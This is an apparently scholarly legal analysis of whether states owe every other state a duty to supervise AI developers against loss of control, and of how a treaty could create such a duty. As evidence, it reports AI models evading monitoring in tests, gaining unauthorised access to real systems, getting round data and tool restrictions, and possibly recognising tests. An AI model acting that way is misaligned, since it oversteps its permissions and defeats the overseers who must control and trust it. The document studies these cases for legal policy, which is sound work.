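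Several governments have expressed the idea of "common concern" in other words, so the absence of the phrase itself matters little. They have described "inherently global" risks that no state can manage alone, which is close to what "common concern" means. A host state that signed the Paris declaration could hardly call its neighbours' questions interference. But according to the Commission's 2021 commentary on the atmosphere, even the exact phrase does not create obligations by itself, so a paraphrase cannot either.

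### Why the declarations count for little as custom

Official statements can be evidence of customary international law. The International Law Commission accepts that they may be a form of state practice, and that public statements and votes on resolutions may show what states believe the law requires. Political declarations are usually not sufficient evidence, because governments often choose that form to avoid legal obligations. A leader who signs one does not normally need parliament's approval, and the other signatories do not expect to be able to sue. When governments write in such a text that they "commit" to something, they are most naturally read as announcing a policy.

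The content does not show *opinio juris* either. The signatories of the 2026 texts mostly ask for standards, institutions and clearer legal frameworks that they do not yet have. A sceptical host state could cite these requests as evidence that no specific duty exists.

Which states make these statements also matters. In a 1969 judgment about the North Sea seabed, the ICJ looked for practice that included the states whose interests were specially affected. For frontier AI these must include the United States and China, and neither signed either of the two declarations of late 2026. Most of the governments that did sign have no frontier developer to restrain, so a duty on host states would place little burden on them. The signatures of Britain, France and Canada count for more, because each has AI companies that stricter supervision would affect.

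The declarations could still matter later, as the 1988 resolution did once states had repeated its main phrase in a treaty. Until something similar happens with AI, states' conduct would be better evidence than their declarations. A law requiring developers to keep their models under control would be stronger evidence if the government that proposed it explained that it owed this to other countries. A diplomatic note telling the host state that it had failed in a legal duty, sent after an incident like the one in July 2026, would also be better evidence than a declaration.

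## Whether a duty to prevent loss of control is owed to all states today

No state is known to have brought a legal claim over loss of control of AI, so an invented case helps to test the law. A company in State A is training a very capable AI system. Evaluators report publicly that, in tests, the system gets around the monitoring software and hides some of what it does. State A has no law requiring a licence to train or run such a system, and its government does nothing about the report. State Z, on another continent, has suffered no harm, but it thinks A is endangering everyone and wants to claim that A is breaking international law.

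Z would have to show that A has a duty to supervise the company, that A owes this duty to all states, and that A is already in breach. The second point is the hardest to show. Z would also need evidence, though proving that A has done nothing is easier than one might expect.

### Harm across borders

Z's most obvious argument rests on the customary duty to use all available means to stop activities under a state's control from causing significant harm abroad. The International Law Commission (2001) set out what this duty involves in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility of the same year. Under the prevention articles, a state must require prior authorisation for such activities and base its decision on an assessment of the risk (Centre for International Law, *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of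 Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2001, unofficial copy). The definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm. State A has no licensing system, so it would seem to be in breach straight away.

Article 1 is an obstacle because it limits the prevention articles to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission explained that it wanted to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. Its commentary requires the harm to follow from a physical quality of the activity. For example, the articles cover the risk that a state's weapons stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk that somebody will fire the weapons at an enemy, because that risk does not follow from the stockpile's physical properties.

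On this reading, the articles would cover a fire at A's data centre that sent toxic smoke over the border. They would probably not cover an AI system that copied itself onto foreign servers and shut down a power grid. Z could reply that software has physical effects too. Sayapin mentions the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies in the United States. But under the commentary, physical damage at the end of a causal chain is not enough, so A has the better argument about the prevention articles.

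Those articles are not a treaty, however, and Article 18 preserves any other duties states have under custom. In an introduction written for the United Nations, the project's last rapporteur recalls that the wider subject had been on the Commission's agenda since 1978, and the limit to physical consequences was partly meant to keep it manageable. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ had described a broader duty not to knowingly let anyone use one's territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court did not restrict that duty to physical consequences, although the case concerned naval mines, which are a physical danger.

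How states treat hacking is the best test of whether the broader duty applies to software. The Netherlands and France have said that a government must act against harmful cyber operations launched from its territory. Israel has doubted that this rule is binding, and UN expert groups have listed it among voluntary norms. Sayapin calls state practice on cyber operations uneven and thinks strategic ambiguity has shaped it as much as legal conviction has. If governments cannot agree that the duty covers hackers they already know about, they are not close to agreeing that it covers an AI system that might escape human control.

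The ICJ's modern statements of the duty to prevent harm also refer to the environment, so Z would have to ask a court to extend the duty to AI. Z would have a good argument, since it would be odd if a state had to stop its factories from poisoning a neighbour's river but could ignore software that might shut down the neighbour's hospitals. A court could well accept it, because the ICJ extended the duty to the climate in 2025 by reasoning from a general principle. But Z could not cite a judgment that already applies the duty to AI.

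### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that shapes what the right to life requires governments to do about uncertain threats.

The human rights part of this argument is stronger. The right to life requires a government to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a rubbish tip, a reservoir and mudslides. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), it said that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and make those in charge take practical measures to protect the public. State A has done none of this. Druzin and colleagues also point out that the threat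 need not come from a human being, since the court has applied the duty to natural disasters. An AI system would not fall outside the right merely because nobody controlled it.

The precautionary part is weaker. Druzin and colleagues show that states have used the precautionary principle beyond environmental protection, in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, which lets governments act provisionally when the science is insufficient. But they also cite sources that point the other way. The WTO's Appellate Body wrote in 1998 that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. The Dutch lawyer Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political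 Rights, has endorsed precaution under the right to life, but in a passage about environmental degradation and climate change.

Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. One reading, which would help Z, is that a government must act on a serious threat even without proof. James Crawford described a more modest version, in which precaution justifies a government that chooses to act. Under that version, State A could restrict its developer and defend the restriction against a trade complaint, but it would not have to impose one. Druzin and colleagues prefer the stronger reading and rely on the 2011 seabed opinion, which made precaution part of due diligence. That opinion is good authority for the seabed and, since 2025, for the climate, but weaker authority for a general rule.

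John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid speculative dangers. Druzin and colleagues answer that the 1992 Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way to reduce a risk, and does not require proof that the benefits of acting exceed the costs. They add that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of precaution, accepts a version of it for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Their answer seems right, but it supports requiring A to inspect the company more readily than requiring A to close it down.

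Z may not need a general principle of precaution. The Human Rights Committee already requires states to act on "reasonably foreseeable threats", and A can hardly call the threat unforeseeable once evaluators have published their report. Precaution would matter more if nobody had tested the system. But the Committee does give governments time to act. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), which concerned islanders threatened by rising seas, it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. It found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, because there was still time to protect the islanders.

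Another problem is whether a state's duty to protect life extends to people outside its borders. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad from activities that originate in its territory. The European Court of Human Rights refused to extend human rights duties this way in 2024 in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case that young people in Portugal brought against more than thirty countries. Z could avoid the problem by relying on A's duty to protect people inside its own borders, which nobody disputes. A loss of control serious enough to threaten Z would threaten them as well.

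A therefore probably has a duty to protect its own population from this kind of foreseeable danger, even if one rejects the wider precautionary argument. Whether Z has any legal interest in that duty is a separate question.

### Whether Z has a legal interest

If A and Z are both parties to the Covenant, Z can cite a 2004 general comment by the Human Rights Committee, which says that every party has a legal interest in every other party's performance of its obligations. The comment is not binding, but it fits the ICJ's reasoning in the torture and genocide cases. The duty would be owed only among parties to the treaty (*erga omnes partes*), so Z could not rely on it if A had not joined. The United States is a party to the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

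To show that State A owes the duty to all states under customary international law, State Z would cite the ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change. The Court relied on a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". Unlike these commons, AI systems are software running on company-owned machines within national territory, so State A would argue that the opinion is not relevant to them.

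Z can fairly answer that A looks at the source of the harm when it should look at what is harmed. Coal-fired power stations also belong to companies and stand on national territory, but they pollute an atmosphere that all states share. The atmosphere should therefore be compared with whatever a loss of control of AI would damage. One candidate is the internet, but it is a poor one, because states exercise jurisdiction over the cables and servers in their territory and do not treat them like the high seas. The other candidate is the safety of humanity as a whole. All states have an interest in that, but it is not a resource or a place, and the Court's reasoning was about resources and places.

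Paragraph 440 could be read to cover protection from runaway AI, but the Court probably did not intend this. The judges began with rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system", and the words "such as" leave a little room for other common goods. However, the judges then turned directly to the environment, and the authority they cited concerned common spaces. If a common good meant anything from which all countries benefit, it would also include financial stability and the control of infectious disease. States would then owe each other far more than most of them suppose, and the Court is unlikely to have meant to decide that with the words "such as".

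Arangio-Ruiz's test of indivisibility would also help Z in the worst cases, where an escaped system would threaten everyone. It works less well for the incidents so far, in which AI models broke into particular organisations' systems. An ordinary duty between A and the country where the victim was located would cover those.

### The argument from importance

The Court's 1970 remark on obligations *erga omnes* supports Z much better, because it relied on the importance of the rights involved and did not mention a shared resource. The Court's 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention described genocide as denying entire human groups the right to exist. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every such group. If all states have a legal interest in the survival of each people, it would be strange if they had no legal interest in the survival of humanity.

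A duty can be *erga omnes* even if a state breaks it through carelessness, because the duty to prevent genocide by others and the duty to protect the climate are both duties of due diligence. This weakens the objection State A would raise, that it has merely failed to supervise a private company. The 1970 examples, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, mostly concern terrible things governments do on purpose.

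A better objection is that the importance of an interest does not create a duty to protect it. The most difficult precedent for Z is the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges accepted that these weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, but still found, by eleven votes to three, that neither customary law nor treaties contained a comprehensive and universal ban on using them.

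Z could try to distinguish the nuclear case. Several states openly relied on nuclear deterrence, and the Court said that it could not ignore this practice, which weighed against a ban. No government claims that it may let AI systems escape human control, and many have said publicly that they want to prevent it. This is a real difference, but it shows only that no similar practice opposes a rule on AI. Z still needs evidence that states have accepted such a rule, and their declarations on AI do not provide it.

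Z could try to fill this gap with the right to life, but the argument would cover too many cases. Protecting life is an existing duty, and the 1970 judgment included "the basic rights of the human person" among the sources of obligations owed to all states. Z would say that the right to life is as basic as any, so A owes this duty to everyone. But the European Court has found violations of the right to life over a badly run rubbish tip. If every failure to regulate a dangerous site breached an obligation owed to the whole world, Z could complain about any unsafe reservoir in State A. Nothing in the 1970 judgment suggests that the judges wanted this, and their later paragraph on human rights treaties suggests that they did not.

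Z could limit its claim to dangers that threaten humanity as a whole. This limit would be sensible, and it would leave local problems such as rubbish tips to the people who live near them, but the ICJ has never adopted it. It would also make Z's case harder to prove, because Z would have to connect a report about one system in one laboratory with a threat to everyone.

The argument from importance is clearly the better of the two, because it fits what people fear about loss of control. But it does not show that A owes Z a customary duty today. A court sympathetic to Z could find such a duty by combining the right to life, the duty to prevent harm and the 1970 judgment, without contradicting any earlier decision. It would be making new law, however, and a cautious court would ask for evidence that states, including those that host the main developers, accept the obligation.

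### Breach before harm

Even if Z won the argument about whom A owes the duty to, A could still argue that it has not breached the duty, because nothing has yet happened to Z or anyone else. Article 14(3) of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), provides that a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs.

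The ICJ applied this rule in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. It held that a state's duty to act begins as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Genocide is Z's best analogy for a duty owed to all states. Relying on it would help Z establish standing, but would also mean that Z could not complain until a catastrophe had happened.

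When a breach occurs depends partly on how one defines the event. If A must prevent loss of control, rather than the damage that might follow, the breach would occur when the system escaped and the company could not readily regain control of it, which might be days or months before anyone was hurt. But the system in A's laboratory has only evaded monitoring during tests. As long as the company can shut it down, the event has not occurred under this definition either.

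Duties to assess and regulate avoid the problem because a state can break them by doing nothing. In paragraph 444 of the climate opinion, the Court listed failing to regulate emissions and failing to carry out an environmental impact assessment as examples of wrongful acts. It added that a state must stop a breach and not repeat it "irrespective of the existence of harm". The Human Rights Committee likewise considers that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies.

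The Court did not say how these duties relate to Article 14(3). Some governments had relied on the rules about continuing and composite breaches to work out when a breach of climate duties begins. The Court answered that the question depended on the facts of each case and was beyond the scope of the opinion. The most natural way to reconcile the texts is to treat "prevent the event" and "take proper care to prevent the event" as different obligations, with Article 14(3) applying only to the first. A respondent could argue that the two are hard to separate, since in the Bosnia case the ICJ described prevention as a duty of conduct and still applied Article 14(3).

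Z should therefore frame its complaint around A's failure to supervise the company. But the lack of a licensing law does not prove a breach. Human rights courts let governments choose their means, and A might already have powers under general safety or criminal law to inspect the laboratory and order a shutdown. If A has such powers and uses them, Z's complaint is weak. If A has no power to find out what the company is doing or to stop it, and does not seek any after reading the evaluators' report, it is hard to see how A is exercising due diligence.

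A would also be entitled to some time to respond. Z could not reasonably claim a breach a week after the report appeared, because governments need to check such findings and legislatures work slowly. But A could investigate and speak to the company long before it passed a law, much as Senegal should have begun its inquiry into Habré as soon as it had reason to suspect him.

Sayapin proposes a continuous duty that would make the position clearer. Governments would have to assess high-impact AI systems before use and maintain institutions that can spot systemic dangers. He also wants information-sharing and joint oversight to become primary obligations. He writes that due diligence "must be reformulated" and that states "should be required" to do these things, so he is arguing for a change in the law. Parts of his proposal already exist in environmental law, but Z could not cite the proposal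 as a statement of what A owes today.

### What Z could prove

A party that alleges a fact before the ICJ normally has to prove it. In the pulp mills case, the Court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse this burden. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to show that their systems are safe before selling them, but they acknowledge that a general reversal of the burden lacks enough international support. The best argument for such a reversal comes from Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in New Zealand's attempt to reopen *Nuclear Tests*. He pointed out that the state creating a danger may hold most of the information about it.

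The existing rules partly allow for this. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain could not gather evidence inside Albania, and the Court said that a state in that position may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. Z would be in a similar position because the system is in a private laboratory in A's territory.

In a complaint about supervision, Z would have to prove that there were plausible signs of serious danger, that A's government knew or should have known about them, and that it did not respond adequately. Z would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. It could use A's public laws to show that A has no licensing system, and the evaluators' report to show what A should have known. It would still have to show how serious the danger is, because that determines how much A had to do.

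The incidents of 2026 suggest what such evidence looks like. On 30 July, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes four such cases. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

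Both sides could use that report. A government in A's position would point out that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, did not hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task. Z would point to a follow-up test in which Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer to the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Z would also note that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company found it only while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and then widened its search to about 481 million.

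Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious behaviour. The company's models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported "minimal real-world impact". The models evaded particular restrictions, which falls far short of escaping human control altogether.

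The October report is more useful as evidence of what a government knows. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. If State A's government had received a similar briefing, it could not claim ignorance, and Z could use the company's statement to prove that the government knew.

Evidence about the overall risk is harder to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger that its models might act against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for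 confidently ruling out misalignment".

State A could cite the conclusion that the risk was low, and this would be a reasonable defence on the day of the review. But the conclusion relied on the limits of the models at the time, which helps Z's case. A government that relies on those limits has to check again whenever the models improve, and they were improving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

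Outsiders can check very little of this. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, described the review as "relatively lightweight" and gave the company a right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A distant government would see only what was left, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to find a breach on that basis. Under *Corfu Channel*, Z could ask the judge to draw inferences from A's silence, but not from the company's, since the company is not a party to the case.

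A more basic problem is that there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies publish their models' scores on behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

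Climate litigation has a much firmer basis. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that the ICJ underscored the role of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change at the outset of its opinion. Governments approve the panel's report summaries line by line, so a state that disputes the main findings in court has to explain why it accepted them earlier. Because states also have to report their emissions, the judges could say that science can determine how much each state has contributed.

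With AI, by contrast, everyone knows which state hosts the laboratory, but how dangerous the system is remains uncertain. The UN's scientific panel on AI could help assess the danger, but it is new, governments do not approve its findings, and no treaty requires states or companies to give it data. Its warnings may put A on notice, but Z could not yet use them to show how much care the danger demanded, as claimants can with the climate panel's reports.

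## What any state could do with such a duty, and how a treaty could create it

Suppose State A does owe every other state a duty to supervise its AI developers, and broke this duty by ignoring the evaluators' report. State Z, which has suffered no harm, could protest, sue, take countermeasures or seek an advisory opinion from the ICJ. A protest is easy, but the other options depend on A's consent, on unsettled law or on votes at the UN. A treaty could remove some of these obstacles for the states that join it.

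### Protest and demand

Z would start by writing to A, since under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that invokes another's responsibility must give notice of its claim. The notice may specify what A should do to comply. A's breach is a failure to act, so to end it A would have to find out what the company is doing and be able to intervene. Z could not insist on a particular statute or on closing the laboratory, since A may choose how to comply. Z could also ask for a guarantee of non-repetition, such as a permanent licensing law.

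Z might do better to ask for information first. Druzin and colleagues cite the *MOX Plant* case, in which Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2001 that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks. A could refuse Z's request on the ground that the ruling was about the sea, but the refusal would be useful evidence if Z later asked a court to draw inferences from A's silence.

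A does not have to do what the letter asks. Legally, the letter mainly serves to establish the dispute that the ICJ requires before it will hear a case, and to stop A from arguing later that Z had accepted the situation. If many governments sent similar letters citing the same duty, the letters would also be evidence of *opinio juris*.

### Taking a host state to court

*Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) counts 74 states that have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction through the optional clause, fewer than 40% of the UN's members. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Fifty-eight of the 74 have attached at least one substantive reservation.

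The United Nations' official list, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, shows whether other actual or potential host states have accepted that jurisdiction. The Court records the British declaration in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017).

| State | Accepts the optional clause? | Main obstacles for Z |
|---|---|---|
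| United States | No; gave notice ending its acceptance in 1985 | Z needs a treaty clause or American consent |
| China | No; in 1972 it refused to recognise the previous government's 1946 declaration | Z needs a treaty clause or Chinese consent |
| France | No; ended its acceptance in 1974 | Z needs a treaty clause or French consent |
| Britain | Yes | Six months' notice; no claims by present or former Commonwealth members; Britain can change its reservations at once |
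| Canada | Yes | Six months' notice; no claims by Commonwealth members; Canada can change its reservations at once |
| Germany, India, Japan | Yes | Reservations differ; Germany's covers military deployments, for example |
| Israel | No; ended its acceptance in 1985 | Z needs a treaty clause or Israeli consent |
| Russia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Not on the list | Z needs a treaty clause or the state's consent |

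Despite its acceptance, Britain could block the case by adding a reservation during the six months' notice period. Canada copied the notice requirement almost word for word in 2023. Penny concludes that Canada now appears to control whether anyone can sue it under the optional clause, and that Britain's declaration probably has no meaningful compulsory effect either. The Court might refuse to accept such a reservation, but Penny considers this a remote possibility. Blocking a case this way would still damage a government politically, because it would be clear which claim the government was avoiding.

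A host state could also add a reservation about AI now, as Britain did for nuclear weapons. According to Parallel Parliament's *International Court of Justice* (2017), the responsible minister explained that Britain's conduct in this field could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". A government competing with a rival to build advanced AI could make the same argument.

There are plenty of possible applicants. Of the 20 countries that signed the September call published by the President of Finland, 11 appear on the UN list as accepting the optional clause. But they could not use the clause to sue the United States or China.

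Only about a third of ICJ cases have relied on the optional clause. More have relied on clauses in particular treaties, but the Council of Europe's AI convention does not give the Court jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a tribunal with jurisdiction may be hard to find outside human rights law.

Human rights law does offer a route in Europe, since the European Convention on Human Rights lets its parties bring complaints against each other. Norway could ask the European Court of Human Rights to decide whether Britain or France had failed to protect people from a dangerous laboratory. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), that court cited the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks seriously and inform the public. Z, on another continent, could not use this route, and nobody could use it against the United States or China.

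### Countermeasures

Z could put pressure on A without going to court. It may recall its ambassador, stop buying A's AI services or refuse to sell A chips, unless a treaty forbids it. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A countermeasure, by contrast, would break an obligation to A, for example by suspending landing rights that a treaty guarantees to A's airlines.

The 2001 articles allow an injured state to take countermeasures under strict conditions. It must call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

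Article 54 leaves open whether an uninjured state such as Z may do the same. A 2000 draft would have let any state take countermeasures against serious breaches of obligations owed to the international community. After governments objected, the International Law Commission replaced that provision with the current text, which preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures".

The Commission knew of some practice but considered it too limited to establish a right. The United States had banned trade with Uganda in 1978 over Idi Amin's atrocities, and European governments had stopped imports from Argentina in 1982 after it invaded the Falkland Islands. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the ICJ had held that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged acts, not the United States, could have taken proportionate countermeasures.

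Opinion and practice have since moved in Z's favour. The Institut de Droit International's 2005 resolution lets every state to which an *erga omnes* obligation is owed take non-forcible countermeasures if the breach is grave and widely acknowledged. Martin Dawidowicz surveyed several decades of practice in a 2017 book and concluded that the law permits countermeasures by uninjured states. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU, the United States and others froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves. But governments usually call such measures sanctions rather than countermeasures, which makes it hard to tell what they think the law allows.

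Governments have been more explicit about cyber operations, but they disagree. Estonia said in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support the victim of an attack, and New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to the idea. France rejected the idea in 2019, and Canada wrote in 2022 that it did not see enough practice or *opinio juris* to support such countermeasures. Most of this debate concerns help for a victim that has asked for it, but Z's case has no victim yet. Costa Rica's position is closer to what Z needs, because it accepts countermeasures by third states against breaches of obligations *erga omnes*. Poland also accepts countermeasures in the general interest, though particularly against breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression.

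Z would be taking a considerable legal risk. If a tribunal later found that A had not broken its duty, or that uninjured states have no right to take countermeasures, Z would be the wrongdoer. Retorsion is safer, and some countries have far more leverage than Z. The Netherlands, for example, signed both of the late-2026 declarations on AI and is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

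### Asking the Court for an opinion

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state can veto the Assembly's request. Accounts of the required majority differ. Inside Climate News' *Is it Time for the World Court to Weigh in* says Vanuatu's climate request needed either a simple or a two-thirds majority, depending on how the Charter is interpreted. Climate Action Network's *#ICJAO Campaign* told supporters that a simple majority would be enough.

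The disagreement arises because the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions" and a simple majority for others. Practice supports the lower threshold. In December 1994 the Assembly requested the opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. Because abstentions do not count as votes cast, this was just under two-thirds, and the Court still gave an opinion.

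The International Court of Justice would probably agree to answer a question about AI. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), it found that the questions were legal and that there was no compelling reason to decline. It has never used its discretion to refuse a request from the General Assembly. UN agencies can also request opinions, but only on matters within their own field. In 1996 the Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's work.

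No government appears to have proposed a request about AI. Such a request could plausibly get enough support, since Vanuatu began with a core group of 18 states and 20 countries signed the September call. Its sponsors would have to win over developing countries that are more worried about access to AI than about loss of control. The United States would probably vote against it, but its vote alone would not stop it.

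A request to the Court could ask what duties states have to supervise developers whose systems might escape human control, and to whom they owe those duties. It should avoid asking how dangerous AI is. The judges might still give an unhelpful answer. In 1996 the Court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is at stake. If the judges found no general duty on AI, host states would cite the opinion for years. Governments that want a treaty may therefore prefer to wait until there is more state practice to show the Court.

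Any member of the Organization of American States could, without a vote, ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on AI and the right to life. A request from Colombia led to the court's 2017 opinion on cross-border environmental harm. An opinion on AI would not be binding, and the United States has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights, but the opinion might encourage other courts to take up the question.

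### The clauses a treaty would need

States could settle most of Z's difficulties by treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) outlines a general treaty with shared objectives, principles and a conference of the parties, and leaves detailed commitments to later protocols. The paper's first priority is a protocol on public safety that covers both deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control.

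**Common concern.** The preamble could acknowledge loss of control of AI as a common concern of humankind. This could help a court conclude that the treaty's duties protect an interest of all the parties, as the preambles of the climate treaties did in 2025, but it would not itself create a duty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that societies share "a common interest" in avoiding catastrophic suffering and loss of life. Their suggested principles do not use the phrase "common concern of humankind", but it would be easy to add.

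The proposed protocol would bar a state from allowing anyone within its "sphere of effective control" to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. Allowing the development would itself break this rule, so other parties could complain before any harm occurred.

The proposal divides AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk need no common restrictions, and those with manageable risk require a national licence that meets global standards. Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run third-tier systems, whose risk is higher but tolerable. Nobody may develop fourth-tier systems until better safety measures reduce their risk.

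The drawback is that someone has to decide which tier a system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for loss of control.

Adding procedural duties that are easy to check would be safer. For example, host states could promise to license developers above a certain size, require independent tests, keep the legal power to stop a training run, and report serious incidents within days. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, suggests that parties might have to notify each other before training an advanced system, or even obtain approval. If a government failed to give notice, other states could show the breach without proving how dangerous the system was.

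**Duties owed to all parties.** Cass-Beggs and colleagues list obligations but do not specify to whom states would owe them. Two sentences would be enough to settle this: "Each party owes the obligations in this part to every other party. Any party may invoke a breach, whether or not the breach has specially affected it." A court might reach this result without the clause, as the ICJ did for the torture and genocide conventions. But lawyers still disagree about which duties in the Paris Agreement the Court's 2025 reasoning covers, and drafters could avoid a similar dispute by listing the articles to which the clause applies.

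The clause should also set out the remedies. Article 55 of the 2001 articles lets states agree on special rules that displace the general ones. The parties could therefore decide whether uninjured members may take countermeasures, and whether they need a treaty body's approval first.

The treaty's jurisdiction clause could be modelled on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets any party to a dispute take it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The United States and China both excluded that article through reservations when they joined, so an AI treaty would have to prohibit such reservations for its clause to bind them. It should also require a long notice period for withdrawal, or a party could leave as soon as it received a complaint. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an "adjudication mechanism" to settle disputes, but do not require that it be the ICJ.

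The treaty should include a non-compliance procedure that lets any party report another's failure to comply to a committee, as the Montreal Protocol does. But an AI committee should be able to gather information inside a country without an invitation. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would require states to cooperate with verification, including the monitoring of AI facilities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger mechanism, which lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another party's territory. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No party has ever used this power. It may still deter cheating, but governments are evidently reluctant to accuse each other so openly, so an AI treaty would need routine inspections as well.

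A more recent draft focuses mainly on verification. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published an agreement meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and ban certain kinds of research. It is much easier to judge whether training exceeds a computing limit than whether it poses an "unacceptable risk". But the parties would have to keep revising the limit because AI methods improve quickly.

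Another gap, which Pearce describes in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, is that a company could do prohibited work in a country with lax rules and profit from it elsewhere. Pearce suggests penalties for developers and looks to the International Criminal Court, which acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to. He thinks governments are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. But inspections could be divided the same way, with the host state inspecting first and the treaty body stepping in if it did not.

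### Host states that stay out

None of these clauses would bind State A if it did not join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Calling the duties *erga omnes partes* does not change this, because A would not be a party. A treaty rule can become customary law and bind states outside the treaty, but that too would probably need support from the host states.

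A small group of states could agree on a treaty sooner than the whole UN. Baker sees this as a strong argument for starting small, but warns that such a treaty would lack legitimacy, since AI developed in a few countries could harm people everywhere. He suggests that the founders commit to a global regime and let any state that accepts the rules join. He cites the 1990 chemical weapons agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a promise to work towards a worldwide ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993.

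If the United States and China made such a treaty alone, Z would not be a party and could not ordinarily enforce it. But the Vienna Convention allows the parties to a treaty to give rights to states outside it. The two governments could state that they owed their duties to all states and that any state could invoke a breach. This would give Z a legal interest without a global negotiation, but the two governments would be unlikely to offer it without pressure from others.

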